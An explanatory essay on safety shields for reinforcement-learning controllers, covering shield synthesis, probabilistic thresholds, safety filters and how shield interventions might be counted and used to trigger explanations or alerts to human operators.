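# Shield interventions as signals for when an AI system should explain itself

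## What is a shield, and what could its interventions tell us?

A shield is software that checks an automated controller's actions as it runs, and blocks or replaces any action that would break a stated safety rule. Researchers build shields mainly for controllers that learned their behaviour from experience, such as the software that flies a drone or steers a car, because these controllers come with no guarantee of safety and are very hard to understand. Each time a shield steps in, it shows that the controller was about to break the rule, which could serve as a cue for the system to explain itself or call a person. Whether this is a good cue is unclear, and depends at least as much on the people who receive the explanation or call as on the shield.

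### Learned policies

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, usually called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings and picks an action. The surroundings change, and the agent receives a new observation and a number, the reward. After many rounds it has a policy, which is a rule for picking the next action from what it observes. A good policy collects a lot of reward over time. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) write this total as R = Σ γᵗrₜ in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, the paper that brought shields to reinforcement learning. Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less than near ones. In most current work the policy is a neural network, so the rule is stored as a large collection of numerical weights, and a person can't simply look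 it up.

The usual mathematical description of the surroundings is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, a reward for each step and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states. ("Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.) *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) uses a delivery drone as its example. The states are the cells of a grid laid over a town, and the wind blows from the southwest. From one cell next to a building, a drone that chooses "north" reaches the cell to the north with probability p, and the wind pushes it into the building with probability 1 − p.

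Nothing in this loop keeps the drone from hitting the building. The agent learns that crashing is bad by crashing, and a penalty for crashes lowers its reward but doesn't prevent them. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) gives an example in which an agent crosses slippery ground beside lava, earning 1 for reaching the goal and losing 1 for sliding into the lava. Without a shield, the agent learned a policy with a reasonable reward but kept sliding into the lava throughout training.

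### Monitors and shields

One response to this problem is to use a runtime monitor, which observes a running system and reports when some condition is met. A shield goes further and changes what the system does. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction between runtime verification, which detects violations, and runtime enforcement, which prevents them, and works through an example that anyone who has used cruise control can follow.

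A car travels at 10 metres per second, 95 metres behind another car that holds 50 kilometres per hour. The gap must stay above 10 metres. The cruise controller is faulty (Sarwar and colleagues assume this; their controller is not a learned one), and if its commands go straight to the engine, the gap eventually falls below the limit. A monitor would report the violation. An enforcer sits between the controller and the car and can change the commands. Nine seconds in, with the gap at about 79 metres, the controller issues a command to accelerate, and the enforcer suppresses it. At about 10.7 seconds, the enforcer inserts a command to decelerate that the controller never issued.

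What strikes me as most relevant in this story is the 79 metres.

The enforcer stepped in at nearly eight times the permitted minimum, when a passenger looking out of the window would have seen nothing wrong. This is normal, because a shield has to act while it can still prevent the harm. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before the edge because past a certain point braking can't stop it in time. A shield's interventions therefore tend to come early and can look unprovoked.

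Shields are one branch of runtime enforcement. *Runtime Consultants* (Fisman and Sudit, 2025) describes them as an adaptation for systems that must act at every step, where an enforcer cannot delay a command as the one in the car example did. The paper focuses on a milder device, the consultant, which recommends a next action that the system can ignore. None of these devices determines what happens after an action is blocked. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics and related systems, therefore treats recovery or human takeover as a separate stage, after monitoring and the filtering of actions.

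### Two places to put a shield

A pre-shield acts before the policy chooses, and gives it a list of allowed actions. A post-shield acts after the policy chooses, letting a safe choice through and replacing an unsafe one. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car at position 3 on a road, with an object at position 7. At distances under 5 metres, only braking is safe. If the car keeps its speed, it will be at position 5 one step later, and from there even braking ends in a collision. A pre-shield would therefore allow only "brake". If the policy chose "keep speed", a post-shield would replace it with "brake".

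Pranger and Könighofer define both through a single quantity, risk(s, a): the probability of eventually breaking the safety rule if the system takes action a in state s and behaves as safely as possible from then on. With a risk threshold δ, which the engineer chooses, the definitions are short:

- The pre-shield allows the set of actions a for which risk(s, a) ≤ δ.
- The post-shield returns a if risk(s, a) ≤ δ, and otherwise returns a fallback action, such as braking.

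The risks come from two inputs. The safety specification is a formal statement of what must never happen. The world model is a simplified description of the environment, often a Markov decision process stripped of everything irrelevant to safety. Engineers compute the risks once, in advance, and store them. (Some shields tolerate no risk at all, and treat the environment as an opponent in a game.)

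Rieder and colleagues use the same numbers to classify states. A state is safe if every action stays within the threshold, critical if only some do, dangerous if none does but no violation has happened yet, and unsafe if a violation has already happened. Interventions therefore come from critical and dangerous states, since the shield has nothing to block in a safe state and is too late in an unsafe one.

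An intervention is one occasion on which a shield blocks or replaces the action that the policy would have taken. For a post-shield, this is an event that a program can record. For a pre-shield, it is a counterfactual, because the policy cannot propose a forbidden action. The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) therefore counts a pre-shield as interfering whenever the action that the agent would take without restrictions is not on the list of allowed actions. Checking this requires querying the policy a second time with the restrictions lifted. A policy trained behind a pre-shield never tried the forbidden actions, so its "preference" for one of them may mean very little, though this is an inference and not a measured result.

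The word "intervention" is best kept for what shields do, with other words for what people do. A human takeover is when a person stops or corrects the system, and a dismissal is when a person sets an alert aside. Medical papers call a dismissal an "override", but in shielding the shield overrides the policy, and in ordinary speech a driver overrides the cruise control. An "override rate of 90 per cent" could therefore describe a terrible policy or a warning that people usually ignore. The term "intervention rate" avoids this ambiguity because it refers only to the share of decisions at which the shield intervenes.

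### The proposal

Each intervention can serve as a record of a conflict between the policy and a safety rule. Obtaining this record takes no extra computation, because the shield already has to check the policy's actions against the rule. The intervention could then trigger a log entry, an explanation, or an escalation, in which the system passes a decision or a report to a person whose job is to respond.

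Parts of this idea have been around for some time. At a 2019 seminar, a working group that included Mathias Blumreiter and Joel Greenyer discussed machines that explain themselves, with an autonomous braking system as an example. Their account in *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (2019) already allows for two ways to trigger an explanation. Either the system detects that something needs explaining, or a user, an engineer or a lawyer asks. The first way requires a detector, and in a shielded system the shield could serve as one. But no published study appears to test the whole chain, from the blocked action to a person who benefits from hearing about it, so the case for the proposal has to rest on evidence about the separate links.

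The claim that this approach takes few resources is correct for computation. A post-shield produces the signal with no extra computation, and Rieder and colleagues generate their explanations from the world model and the specification alone, which adds little. Most of the effort is human, because someone has to design the message for its reader, and the reader has to read it.

Different people need different explanations of an intervention. An operator supervising the car may want to know immediately why it will not keep its speed. A bystander who sees it brake for no visible reason has a simpler question and no control over the car. A developer probably cares less about any single intervention than about where interventions are frequent. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), a paper on a draft engineering standard for transparency, distinguishes five groups to whom a system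 should be transparent: users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. The list omits developers because the standard makes them responsible for providing transparency. For investigators, Winfield and colleagues want the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which is a good argument for logging interventions.

*Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde, 2026) reviewed 105 studies and found systems that explain continuously, systems that explain on request, and systems that explain when some criterion is met, such as an anomaly. Continuous explanation means an answer is always available, but Beyer and colleagues warn that the volume may lead users to overlook the important parts. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) makes the same point with a self-driving car, which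 should probably not explain every turn it makes. Explanation on request avoids this problem but relies on people to notice when they should ask. The third approach requires choosing a criterion, and how to do so is unresolved. Beyer and colleagues list the automatic timing of explanations among the open research problems.

### What has to be true for it to work

For a shield intervention to work as a signal that an AI system should explain itself, it must have a definite meaning and occur when somebody needs an explanation. There must also be something useful to say about it, and people must still be paying attention to explanations.

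An intervention means only that, according to the world model, the risk of an action exceeded the threshold. Könighofer and colleagues stress that a shield's guarantees are always relative to its model, and that a shield cannot protect against a danger the model leaves out. The threshold is also an engineer's choice. In one of Rieder and colleagues' test environments, a grid of slippery ice with holes in it, the shield blocks a step north because the estimated probability of ending in a hole is 0.08, above the threshold of 0.075. An engineer willing to tolerate more risk could have set a higher threshold, and the shield would have allowed the same step by the same policy.

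Even a meaningful intervention may not interest anyone. If a car's shield reduces its speed slightly and the journey continues, the passenger has arguably lost nothing by not hearing about it. The relevant measure is precision, the share of alerts that concern cases needing attention. But precision may not be enough, because a signal can be accurate and still not be worth acting on. *RESCUE* (2026) reports tests of runtime monitors for robots in which the monitors met the usual detection and timing criteria in 61 of 75 verdicts. Yet under the two main conditions, both with a strong policy, no monitor demonstrably lowered costs compared with never responding to an alarm. Changing the response to the same alarm could improve the outcome. Those responses were changes to the robot's behaviour, not explanations, so the result applies to explanations only by analogy.

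A useful explanation is hard to produce because a shield is typically a huge table of states and allowed actions, with no reasons attached. Rieder and colleagues turn it into small decision trees, with rules such as "the object is less than 5 metres away, so only braking is safe", but they have yet to test these with users. The conclusion of *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* still lists as an open question whether shields can be explained in ways that increase trust. Such an explanation also covers only why the shield refused the action, when the operator may well want to know why the policy chose it.

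The last condition concerns the audience. People respond less and less to alerts that are frequent, repetitive or mostly false, which is known as alert fatigue. This links the fourth condition to the second, since each unneeded message makes people less likely to read the next one. Log entries largely avoid the problem because they interrupt no one, but escalations are fully exposed to it because they achieve nothing unless a person responds.

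## How is a shield built, and what does an intervention prove?

An intervention has a definite meaning only if the shield follows a definite rule for blocking actions. In the main line of research, engineers write the safety specification and the world model, and an algorithm derives the shield's rule from the two. Researchers call this shield synthesis. The algorithm checks each action against one particular criterion, and an intervention proves only the result of that check.

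### Traffic lights and drones

*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for hardware designs that are too complex to verify in full. Its example is a controller for the traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road. The controller may have to respond to car sensors, pedestrian buttons, the time of day and the weather, but only a few of its properties are critical. The two roads must never have green at once, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must have red for a moment before green passes from one to the other. The shield enforces only these rules, and nobody has to analyse the controller itself, which is a large part of the method's appeal for neural networks.

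A shield that showed red to both roads all day would be safe but useless, so Bloem and colleagues also require minimum interference. The shield may not change the controller's output until a violation has become unavoidable in the worst case, and it must hand back control soon afterwards. Their "k-stabilizing" shields may deviate from the controller for at most k consecutive steps after an error. If the controller makes a second error during that time, the shield enters a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the rules but no longer keeps its output close to the controller's.

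This recovery period complicates the reading of interventions as signals. Könighofer, Alshiekh and colleagues (2017), in *Shield synthesis*, a longer journal article, compare two shields on a simplified crossing. The controller makes a single mistake, in step 2, when it gives both roads green:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | red, red | green, green | green, red | green, red | red, red |
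| Shield A | red, red | red, green | red, red | green, red | red, red |
| Shield B | red, red | red, red | green, red | green, red | red, red |

Shield A corrects the mistake by leaving the second road on green. In step 3 the controller outputs green for the first road, which would switch green directly from one road to the other, so shield A has to intervene again. Shield B had set both roads to red, so it needs no second correction. Shield A's second intervention results from its first correction, and it would be wrong to read it as a second fault in the controller.

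One correction by a shield can force further corrections without end. *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues, 2019) describes a drone that a human operator directs through an automated planner. One safety rule requires the drone to leave a restricted zone within two time steps. When the operator wants it to stay there, the shield sends it out. The planner continues to issue commands as if the drone were still in the zone, and its next waypoint may not be reachable from the drone's real position, in which case the shield has to change that command too, and possibly the one after it. Since a single violation can lead to an endless deviation, no k-stabilizing shield exists for this mission. The paper's "admissible" shields guarantee the fastest possible recovery wherever a guarantee is possible. Where none is possible, they choose the correction after which the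 deviation would end soonest with some cooperation, for instance if the operator lets the drone wait somewhere long enough for its real position to match the one the planner assumes.

An obvious way to get that cooperation would be to tell the operator what has happened. Humphrey and colleagues hope that shields will lower the burden on operators, but they do not discuss explaining the corrections to them. Könighofer and colleagues discuss explanations in the second part of their article, where a shield gives a drone operator a list of safe commands to choose from. They consider simple and intuitive explanations of any interference necessary, and they call shields that can provide them "explanatory shields". The idea of explaining a shield's interference is therefore almost as old as shields themselves, and it is still current. The abstract of Bettina Könighofer's lecture at ECOOP (2026),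 a programming conference, ends with ways of representing shields that make their decisions understandable to people.

The drone operator whose options have shrunk already knows what they wanted to do and has an immediate reason to ask why they can't. When a shield blocks a learned policy, though, the explanation goes to someone who made no choice and may not have noticed any conflict.

### The algorithm

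A traffic-light shield needs only the rules, because the lamps do exactly what the output tells them to. A drone or a water tank responds to an action in ways that depend on the physical world, so when Alshiekh and colleagues adapted shields to reinforcement learning, they added a world model. Their algorithm runs once, before the agent starts to learn:

1. Engineers write the safety specification in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. Software translates it into an automaton, a diagram of states and transitions that enters an error state once the sequence of events breaks the rule.
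2. The world model becomes a second automaton. It has to permit everything the real environment can do, and it may permit more.
3. The algorithm combines the two. Each state of the combination pairs a state of the specification with a state of the world model.
4. It treats the combination as a game. In each round an imaginary opponent decides what the environment does, and then the system chooses an action. The system wins if the specification's error state never comes up. By convention it also wins if the environment does something that the world model excludes, because the shield only has to work where the model is right.
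5. It computes the winning region W, the set of states from which the system can win no matter what the opponent does.
6. In a state g, after an observation l, the shield allows the actions that lead into the winning region: {a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W}, where δ gives the next state of the game.

A post-shield applies the same test only to the action the policy proposes. If the policy ranks its preferred actions, the shield can take the first safe one.

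The fifth step provides all of the shield's foresight by working backwards from the unsafe states. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes an algorithm that starts with the set of unsafe states and adds every state in which, whatever the agent does, the environment can respond in a way that leads into the set. It repeats this until there are no more states to add. The states left outside the set form the winning region. In the delivery drone's grid, a cell beside a building joins the set in the first round, because the wind can push the drone into the building whether it flies north or east. The second round adds cells from which the wind can force the drone into one of those cells, and later rounds continue outwards in the same way. The running time grows only in proportion to the size of the graph.

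In every state of the winning region, at least one action keeps the system in the region, so the shield always has an action to allow, as long as the world behaves as the model permits.

### The water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Water flows in only while the inlet valve is open, at 1 to 2 litres per second. Between 0 and 1 litres flow out each second. The valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds, to limit wear, and the tank must never overflow or run dry. The policy's own task is to save energy. It has to learn how the heater's consumption depends on the water level, because that relationship isn't specified.

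In temporal logic, with G for "always" and X for "one second later", the rules about the water level are G(level > 0) and G(level < 100). The rule about closing the valve is

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)).

This means that if the valve is open now and closed a second later, it stays closed for two more seconds. A fourth formula sets the same rule for opening. The automaton distinguishes only levels below 1 litre, from 1 to 99 litres, and above 99 litres, so in effect the shield has to keep the level between 1 and 99 litres.

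The combined game has 602 states, and the resulting shield prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres. A reader can find this number by hand with the backward computation. In the worst case, an open valve adds 2 litres a second while nothing flows out:

| Seconds for which the valve must still stay open | Highest safe level (litres) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99 |
| 1 | 97 |
| 2 | 95 |
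| 3 | 93 |

A valve that opens must stay open for three seconds, which can add 3 × 2 = 6 litres. If it opens at 93 litres, the level can rise to at most 99 before the valve can close, but if it opens at 94, the level can reach 100. Similarly, a valve that closes must stay closed for three seconds, during which up to 3 litres can drain, so it may close only at 4 litres or more, the minimum that Alshiekh and colleagues report.

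### What a blocked opening proves

Suppose that the policy tries to open the valve at 95 litres, and the shield blocks it. Whether the tank would have overflowed depends on the flows over the next three seconds. Here are four possibilities, with invented flows that all lie within the limits of the model:

| Inflow (litres per second) | Outflow (litres per second) | Level after three seconds |
|---|---|---|
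| 1.0 | 1.0 | 95.0 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 98.0 |
| 1.8 | 0.1 | 100.1 |
| 2.0 | 0.0 | 101.0 |

In the first two cases the valve could have opened, stayed open for its three seconds and closed again safely. To reach 100 litres, the water has to rise by at least 5 litres in three seconds, or about 1.67 litres a second. Suppose the flows stay constant over the three seconds, are independent of each other, and are equally likely to take any value in their ranges. The chance of an overflow is then ½ × (1/3)² = 1/18. The shield would therefore prevent one overflow, on average, for every 18 times it blocked the valve from opening at this level.

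The probabilities are made up, but the method itself creates the gap between "could" and "would". Alshiekh and colleagues point this out for a state in their own game where the shield disables closing the valve. They write that the failure might not actually follow, but the shield has to treat everything consistent with the model as possible. An intervention by such a shield therefore proves only that a violation was possible under the model, not that the shield prevented an accident.

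In the invented case, the explanation "An overflow was prevented" would therefore be false about 17 times out of 18, while "opening the valve now could have caused an overflow" would be true every time. A system that regularly sends the first message raises false alarms even though its shield works perfectly.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield like this is no more cautious than its world model requires. If the shield blocks an action after some history of events, that action leads outside the winning region, so the opponent in the game can force a violation using only events that the model permits. Now suppose the environment is consistent with the history and the model, and every permitted event has some chance of happening. Any violation of a safety rule takes a finite number of steps, so after the blocked action a violation has a probability above zero, whatever the policy does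 later. Nothing in the model or the history rules out this environment, so a shield that guarantees safety in every environment consistent with them has to block the action.

The shield's interference is proved minimal only relative to the model. If the engineers learned that the inflow never exceeds 1.2 litres a second, three seconds could add only 3.6 litres, and a new shield would let the policy open the valve at 95 litres. The intervention would disappear without any change to the policy or the tank. Missing information leads to more interventions. *Towards Responsible AI*, for example, adapts shields to delayed observations, where the shield has to allow for every state the system may have reached since the last reading.

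A shield's model can also be deliberately pessimistic. In one demonstration in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the delivery drone shares its grid with a second drone, which, in the shield's model, actively tries to cause a collision. The shielded agent never violated the specification and learned the task in a fraction of the time an unshielded agent needed. But an intervention by this shield shows only that a hostile drone could have forced a collision, which is a weak reason to alert anyone if the second drone is also just delivering parcels.

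An intervention also does not by itself prove a lapse by the policy. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways of training a policy behind a post-shield. The first penalizes the blocked action, and the second gives it the reward that the replacement action earned. The second method does not discourage the policy from proposing unsafe actions, and an optimal policy may well include them, because the shield replaces them with safe ones each time. Such an intervention results from how the engineers set up the training, and presenting it to an operator as a lapse by the policy would be misleading.

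### Accepting some risk

Worst-case reasoning does not work when nothing is completely safe. A drone cannot rule out a collision with another aircraft that behaves very erratically, so a shield that required this guarantee would keep the drone on the ground. Probabilistic shields model the environment's behavior with probabilities instead of treating it as an opponent, and block an action only if its risk exceeds a threshold.

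The risk calculation needs a horizon h, the number of steps that the shield looks ahead. Written out from the definition that Pranger and Könighofer give, it is

riskₕ(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · mₕ₋₁(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, P is the probability of each one, and mₕ₋₁(s′) is the lowest probability of a violation that any behaviour could achieve from there in the remaining h − 1 steps. An unsafe state has m = 1. Any other state has m = 0 once no steps remain, and with steps remaining its m is the risk of its safest action. The computer fills in these values from the end of the horizon backwards, and the shield compares each risk with the threshold ε (Pranger and Könighofer's δ). In their software, an engineer can request all this in a few lines. Their example asks for the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps, and sets the threshold to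 0.05.

The horizon is finite because an infinite one would make the shield almost as strict as a worst-case shield. Given unlimited time, even a very rare failure will happen eventually. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests setting the horizon to the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time that a safety procedure takes.

In the tank example with the invented flows, the risk of opening the valve at 95 litres is 1/18, or about 0.056, so a shield with ε = 0.05 would block the opening. Such an intervention is more informative than one from a worst-case shield, which also blocks actions whose dangers are possible but extremely unlikely. It still does not show that a violation was likely, because a shield with this threshold can block an action that had a 94 per cent chance of causing no violation.

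The calculation also treats each decision separately. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows this with a chain of four decisions. At each one, the agent can take a safe action or one that leads to a bad state with probability 0.1, and the total risk must not exceed 0.1. The shield allows the risky action at the first decision because the agent could take only safe actions afterwards. If the agent avoids the bad state, the shield allows the risky action again for the same reason. A policy that takes it all four times ends up in a bad state with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent, and the shield never intervenes. Some shields track past risks, but they tend to be conservative and hard to compute.

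The same article tests how much the threshold matters. A drone has to deliver a package without hitting a building, and in each cell of the grid the wind has a 5 per cent chance of pushing it off course. The horizon is 20 steps. Without a shield, the agent learned to fly the shortest and narrowest route, which carried a relatively high risk of collision. With ε at 0.03 or 0.05, it still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further away from them. With ε at 0, it took a long detour around them and earned a lower final reward. Lower thresholds led to fewer violations during training. Surprisingly, the agents that could take a little risk learned faster and earned more than both the unshielded agent and the one that could take none.

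A policy that heads for the gap between the buildings therefore triggers an intervention at ε = 0 but not at ε = 0.03, so an explanation that mentions the wind and the walls should also mention the threshold.

### Nudging instead of blocking

The shields described so far all choose from a list of separate actions, such as "open" and "close". When actions vary continuously, as steering angles and motor forces do, engineers usually call the shield a safety filter. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design, which works like a post-shield, substituting a safe action when the proposed action's safety margin is too small.

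Some filters discard the proposed action and use a backup controller. Others project the action, which means that they look for the closest action that is still safe:

ã = the safe action b that minimises ‖b − a‖.

Imagine a car whose policy requests an acceleration of 2.0 metres per second squared when the most that is safe is 1.9. A filter that replaces actions might brake, while one that projects them would accelerate at 1.9, a change too small for anyone in the car to feel. If the policy requested 5.0, the projecting filter would again accelerate at 1.9. A log that records only whether the filter intervened would treat corrections of 0.1 and 3.1 as the same event, although the second is a far better reason to look for a fault in the policy. A log of executed accelerations would not distinguish them either, since both entries would read 1.9. Cao and colleagues note that this loss of information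 also hampers learning, because the agent sees identical outcomes from different proposals. To support explanations, the filter should record both the proposed and the executed action.

Projection at least leaves a clear line between intervening and not intervening. Cao and colleagues remove the line, because abrupt corrections make training unstable. In their system the executed action is always a mixture,

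ã = (1 − λ) · a + λ · a_safe,

where a is the policy's proposal, a_safe comes from a safe controller, and the weight λ rises from 0 to 1 as the risk of the present state grows. Training can even adjust how steeply it rises. They tested the design on simulated tasks and on a physical cart that balances a pole, and report safety as strong as that of standard filters, with smoother learning.

It is a good design for control and an awkward one for the proposal to use interventions as cues. If the safe controller contributes 2 per cent of the action at one moment and 40 per cent a few seconds later, there is no single occasion on which the shield stepped in. Somebody would have to pick a value of λ at which the system sends an explanation, and the synthesis gives no guidance on which value to pick. (Cao and colleagues do keep the option of a hard trigger for particular unsafe actions, and those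 events would still be usable.)

### Models learned from data

The proofs above all assume a correct world model. Pranger and Könighofer's software automates most of the other work, but they say that someone still has to specify the model, which can take considerable effort and expertise. Engineers also have to write a function that maps sensor readings to a state of the model. If that function is wrong, the shield looks up the risk of a situation that the system isn't in.

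An alternative is to learn the model, as in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026). Engineers supply only the list of which states can follow which, and the software estimates the probabilities while the agent trains. Most of the paper's estimators produce an interval for each probability, which narrows as data come in. Suppose an action has a 10 to 30 per cent probability of leading to an unsafe state, and the limit is 20 per cent. A "robust" shield uses the upper bound and blocks the action, while an "optimistic" shield uses the lower bound and allows it.

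Brorholt and colleagues point out that a robust shield cannot distinguish an action known to be risky from one for which the estimate is too coarse to tell, so an intervention does not prove that the action was dangerous. A person needs to respond differently to a known danger than to a lack of data. The system could help them distinguish the two by reporting the intervals along with the intervention, since a wide interval points to a lack of data. Brorholt and colleagues do not test this.

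Early in training, interventions mostly reflect a lack of data. In the default setup, the shield is meant to allow only actions with a risk of at most 5 per cent over the next 100 steps. Before the first update of the model, after 1,000 episodes of training, almost no actions met this limit under the robust shields. In such a state, the shield switches to a fallback rule and allows the actions whose estimated safety is within one percentage point of the best available. An intervention under this rule means only that another action looked slightly safer, based on very little data.

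A learned shield can block the safer choice. In one of the five test environments, a simulated aircraft has to keep its distance from another plane. The agent found an imperfect route early on and gathered a lot of data about it, which made the route look safer than less explored ones. The robust shield then kept the agent on that route, even though a safer one may have existed. With the default settings, the final policy still produced unsafe episodes 8.3 per cent of the time. This weakens the inference that an action was the dangerous one because the shield blocked it. Learned shields can still make an agent much safer. In another environment, where the agent collects rewards close to a gravity well, the unshielded policy ended in an unsafe episode 99.2 per cent of the time, compared with about 4 per cent for the policy with the default shield.

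The shield's horizon also matters. In an environment called "crossroads", the agent chooses once between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, then follows its choice for 100 steps. With horizons of up to 75 steps, the learned policy took the risky road and 40.1 per cent of its episodes were unsafe, while horizons of 100 steps or more led to no unsafe episodes. The same choice can therefore trigger an intervention from one shield but not another because their horizons differ.

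Learned models can still provide some statistical guarantees. One estimator that Brorholt and colleagues compare produces intervals that contain all the true probabilities with a chosen confidence, 90 per cent in their experiments. It needs a lot of data, and its intervals sometimes stayed too wide to be useful. Their default estimator learns faster but lacks this guarantee.

Some shields are not synthesised at all. *Aero-VPA* (2026), a study of fast drone flight, developed its shield by trial and error on 36 simulated missions. The first version limited the drone whenever its uncertainty was high, for an average of 18 seconds per mission, and many flights ran out of time. The second version raised the number of successful missions from 7 without a shield to 20, although the developers had tuned it on these same missions. The drone also crashed in 9 of the 36 missions, and in 7 of those 9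 the shield was flying it at the time. An intervention by this shield proves that a hand-tuned condition was met, but not that the policy's own action could have led to a crash or that the replacement was any safer.

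## How are interventions counted, and what does a high rate mean?

A single intervention shows only that one action failed the shield's check, so developers judge a policy by how often its actions fail. They assume that a good policy seldom needs correcting. But a high rate is not an obvious cue for an explanation, because the rate depends on what counts as one intervention and can rise or fall for reasons that have little to do with danger.

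### The intervention rate

Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, define the intervention rate as

IR = E[1(π(x) ∉ A(x))].

Here x is the current state, π(x) is the action the policy proposes, and A(x) is the set of actions the shield allows. The function 1(·) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over the states the system visits. If the shield changes 40 of 1,000 decisions, the estimated rate is 4 per cent.

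The average covers the states the system visits while the shield is active, and the shield affects which states those are. For example, a robot's policy might drive it into a wall. Without a shield, the robot hits the wall once and the run ends. With a shield, it stops short of the wall, but the policy proposes the same move at the next step and the shield blocks it again, perhaps hundreds of times. This single mistake produces a very high rate, which greatly overstates the number of collisions the shield prevented.

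Stolz and colleagues treat a high intervention rate as a sign that the shield and the policy are misaligned, and either one could be at fault.

### Forty interventions or three events

Suppose that a warehouse robot makes ten deliveries of 100 steps each. Its shield replaces an unsafe speed with the closest safe one, and it intervenes 40 times. In this invented log, the 40 interventions belong to three events:

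| Steps | Event | Interventions | Size of each correction (metres per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 141–171 | The robot follows a trolley slightly too closely | 31 | 0.02 |
| 520–527 | The robot takes a corner too fast | 8 | 0.10 |
| 583 | The robot drives towards a person at full speed | 1 | 1.50 |

A developer who read ten of the 40 entries at random would have only a one in four chance of seeing the entry about the person. Most of what they read would be about the trolley. Other ways of counting the same log give that entry much more weight:

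| What is counted | Result | Share due to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions per step | 40 in 1,000 (4%) | 2.5% |
| Events | 3 in 1,000 steps | 33% |
| Total size of the corrections | 2.92 | 51% |
| Total squared size | 2.34 | 96% |

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) describes the squared distance between the proposed and the executed action as a common training penalty for policies that trigger the shield. This distance works equally well as a measure of how much the shield changed the action.

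Counting by episode, meaning one run from start to finish, also fails to separate the person from the corner, because both fall in the same delivery. The robot had interventions in two of its ten deliveries, or 20 per cent. If it gave up on the delivery with the corner and the person, and the next one was a second attempt with the same parcel, the ten episodes cover only nine tasks, and the share rises to 22 per cent. A second robot that made 40 unrelated mistakes, spread over all ten deliveries, would have the same rate per step as the first but a rate per episode of 100 per cent.

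Counting events requires a rule for when one event ends and the next begins. If an event ends after ten steps without an intervention, the log contains three events. If it ends after 60, the log contains two, because only 55 such steps separate the corner from the person. Under the 60-step rule, a system that sent one message at the start of each event would report the corner but not the person.

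The number of interventions also depends on how often the controller makes decisions. If the robot made ten decisions in the time it now takes to make one, following the trolley would produce about 310 interventions instead of 31, though people in the warehouse would see no difference. The rate per step would barely change, but a system that sent a message for every intervention would send ten times as many.

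The number of interventions can be ambiguous even within a single step if the policy submits a ranking of actions. If the shield rejects "accelerate" and "keep speed" before accepting "brake", a log could record one intervention or two rejections. Two rejections suggest that the policy is further from safe behaviour than one rejection would, so a log that stores only the final replacement omits useful information.

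The size of a correction indicates its importance better than a count of interventions does, but size can be hard to measure. When a shield replaces "keep speed" with "brake", there is no obvious distance between the two. Where distances exist, someone has to decide how many degrees of steering equal one metre per second. A large correction in an empty corridor may also matter less than a small one beside a person. *Towards Responsible AI* lists equal treatment of all interventions as a drawback of its definitions, and suggests assigning each a numerical cost suited to the problem.

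In *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints*, Mguni, Yang and colleagues study controllers that decide when to act and how strongly, for example when to give insulin to simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. Each action uses up part of a budget according to its cost, and the researchers separately report how many times the controller acted. These are a controller's own actions, not a shield's corrections, but a shield's log could also record cost and count separately.

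A log could also record which safety rule caused each intervention. The shield in the experiment by Stolz and colleagues has ten constraints, one for each obstacle, but their intervention rate pools all ten. Separate counts would show whether one obstacle accounts for most of the interventions, which would be a good start for an explanation. Sometimes, though, no single rule is responsible. In the water tank example, the shield keeps the valve closed at 95 litres because the tank must not overflow and an open valve must stay open for three seconds. Without the three-second rule, the valve could open, let in at most 2 litres and close again. If the log listed only the overflow rule, it would mislead readers into thinking that 95 litres is too full.

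Intervention figures from different publications are hard to compare because interventions can be counted in so many units. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that handle objects, describes safety evaluation as a whole as similarly fragmented. Some studies measure plan screening, while others measure safe completion, failure detection, recovery or contact quality.

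### Choices that a pre-shield prevents

All these counts rely on the policy proposing an unsafe action and the shield correcting it. This never happens with a pre-shield, so a program has to query the policy again without the restrictions to get a count.

*Towards Responsible AI* uses an "interference set" to cover both kinds of shield. The set contains every situation (a history of observations and actions plus the latest observation) in which the unrestricted policy has any chance of choosing an action that the shield would forbid or change. The thesis proves that, for worst-case shields built from the winning region, the set is empty if the policy is certain to obey the safety rule on its own. A non-empty set for such a shield therefore means that the policy is not certain to obey the rule without the shield.

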